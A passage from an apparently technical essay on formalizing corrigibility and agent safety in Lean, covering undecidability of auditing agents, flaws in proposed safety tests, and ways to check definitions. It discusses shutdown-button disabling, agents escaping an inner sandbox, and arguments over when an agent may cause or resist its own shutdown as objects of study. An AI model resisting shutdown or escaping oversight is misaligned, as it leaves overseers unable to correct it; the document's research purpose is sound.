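`everBad` contains the codes that output 1 on some history. The theorem is that no program can decide whether a given code is in `everBad`. The proof uses Rice's theorem, so it only needs one code that always outputs 1 and another that never does.

The result that no program can correctly sort agents into safe and unsafe requires agents to be represented as programs. If agents were Lean functions, classical logic would supply a function that sorts them correctly, and the claim that no *program* can do so would not type-check, because functions have no numbering. The result also requires a definition that some agents satisfy and others violate. If no action can reach the button, no agent ever disables it, and a program that always outputs "safe" classifies every agent correctly.

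Two of Nayebi's further claims probably could not be proved formally as he states them. One, a corollary about auditors with oracles, places EVERBAD among the sets defined by "for every time *t*, ...", but the proof derives that form for the complement of EVERBAD. Without an oracle, a program can confirm a violation by running the agent until one occurs. If another program could confirm safety, the two together would decide EVERBAD, which he has proved impossible.

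The other claim is that an efficient randomized test can decide whether the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps is exactly 0. The test samples runs and returns "safe" if the estimated probability is below one quarter, so an agent that commits a violation in one run out of ten would usually pass. Sampling can show that violations are probably rare but can't rule them out. If the number of coin tosses is finite, an auditor could check every possible run, though this may take exponential time.

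### Lean projects near corrigibility

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked definition of corrigibility, or a proof that an agent satisfies one. Some Lean projects cover related subjects, such as *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which checks workflows for agents built on language models but doesn't deal with shutdown. It verifies that each step's requirements follow from what earlier steps establish, assuming the language model carries out each step correctly.

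*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has Lean proofs about programs that revise themselves, and includes a file listing each statement not yet checked. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models human oversight of AI. Its seventeen Lean theorems use no axioms, but they cover only the part of the argument about ordered sets, not the results that need real analysis.

### Every system maximizes something

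Agency itself has an easy definition that fails in the same way. Soares and colleagues describe rational agents, in a footnote, as those that attempt to maximize expected utility "according to some utility function". If we drop "attempt", which is hard to formalize, we get:

```lean
def Maximizes {H A : Type} (u : H → A → ℝ) (π : H → A) : Prop :=
  ∀ h a, u h a ≤ u h (π h)

theorem all_agents {H A : Type} (π : H → A) :
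    ∃ u : H → A → ℝ, Maximizes u π :=
  ⟨fun _ _ => 0, fun _ _ => le_refl _⟩
```

A policy π maximizes *u* if no action ever has a higher utility than the one π chooses. The theorem is that every policy maximizes some utility function, even the policy of a stone or of a program that acts at random. The proof uses the utility function that is always 0.

Excluding constant functions doesn't help, because every policy still maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. We could require utility to depend only on the outcome, but constant functions meet that requirement. If we require this and also ban ties, an agent that takes an apple over a pear on Monday and a pear over an apple on Tuesday no longer maximizes any allowed utility function, so the definition excludes it. But the definition then also excludes agents that like variety or are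 indifferent between fruits.

### Checking what a definition means

The simplest method is to list cases the definition should accept or reject and prove in Lean that it handles them correctly, as in the table of five agents. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), on self-improving coding agents, publishes examples of this kind alongside its theorems to show that the theorems' assumptions aren't contradictory. The method covers only the cases somebody thought of. The agent that replaces the programmers' judgement with a coin toss would have passed all the tests in the table.

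Another method is to write two definitions independently and prove them equivalent. The proof is good evidence that they match the informal meaning if they start from different ideas, as Senellart and Gnatenko's two definitions of NP do. But it isn't evidence if both definitions share a flaw. For example, in the `World` model, "never disables the button" and "never rewrites its own code" are true of every agent, so Lean can prove them equivalent even though they mean different things.

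A failed equivalence can also be informative. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and shows that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and avoids harm to the user. As Nayebi restates it, the definition requires the human to choose shutdown whenever continuing looks worse. Nayebi proves that without such a requirement, an agent can be corrigible and still harmful. In his example, acting costs 2, shutting down costs 1, and a careless overseer always approves.

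A characterization theorem proves that a definition picks out exactly the things with certain properties, as Solovay's theorem does for the provability logic GL. Corrigibility has no such theorem, partly because people disagree about which properties it should have. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since an agent about to do something catastrophic might be right to do so. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defends agents that want to be shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches an "informal theorem" about a similar goal, mainly to make its assumptions explicit. One of them is that the AI presses the button as soon as it can break out of an inner sandbox. Formalizing all of these views faithfully would produce several definitions that aren't equivalent.

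The remaining option is expert review. In *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematical papers into Lean, Lean checks that the code is well-typed and the proofs are complete, while a separate judge checks properties such as whether a proof follows the original argument. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) warns readers not to take a theorem's name as proof of anything beyond its description. Its Lean proofs mention quantities called legitimacy and friction but don't certify that these quantities measure legitimacy or friction.

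Reviewers can notice what a model lacks, as Thorstad did with the missing request, but they are less reliable at spotting flaws in definitions that read well. Nayebi's definition of a functional switch sounds right in English, and a reader has to substitute one set into another to see that every switch satisfies it. Reviewers would have to do the same for each of the ten definitions behind Duclaux and colleagues' theorems. They could make this easier by asking for one more Lean proof, showing that the switch is broken in some state.
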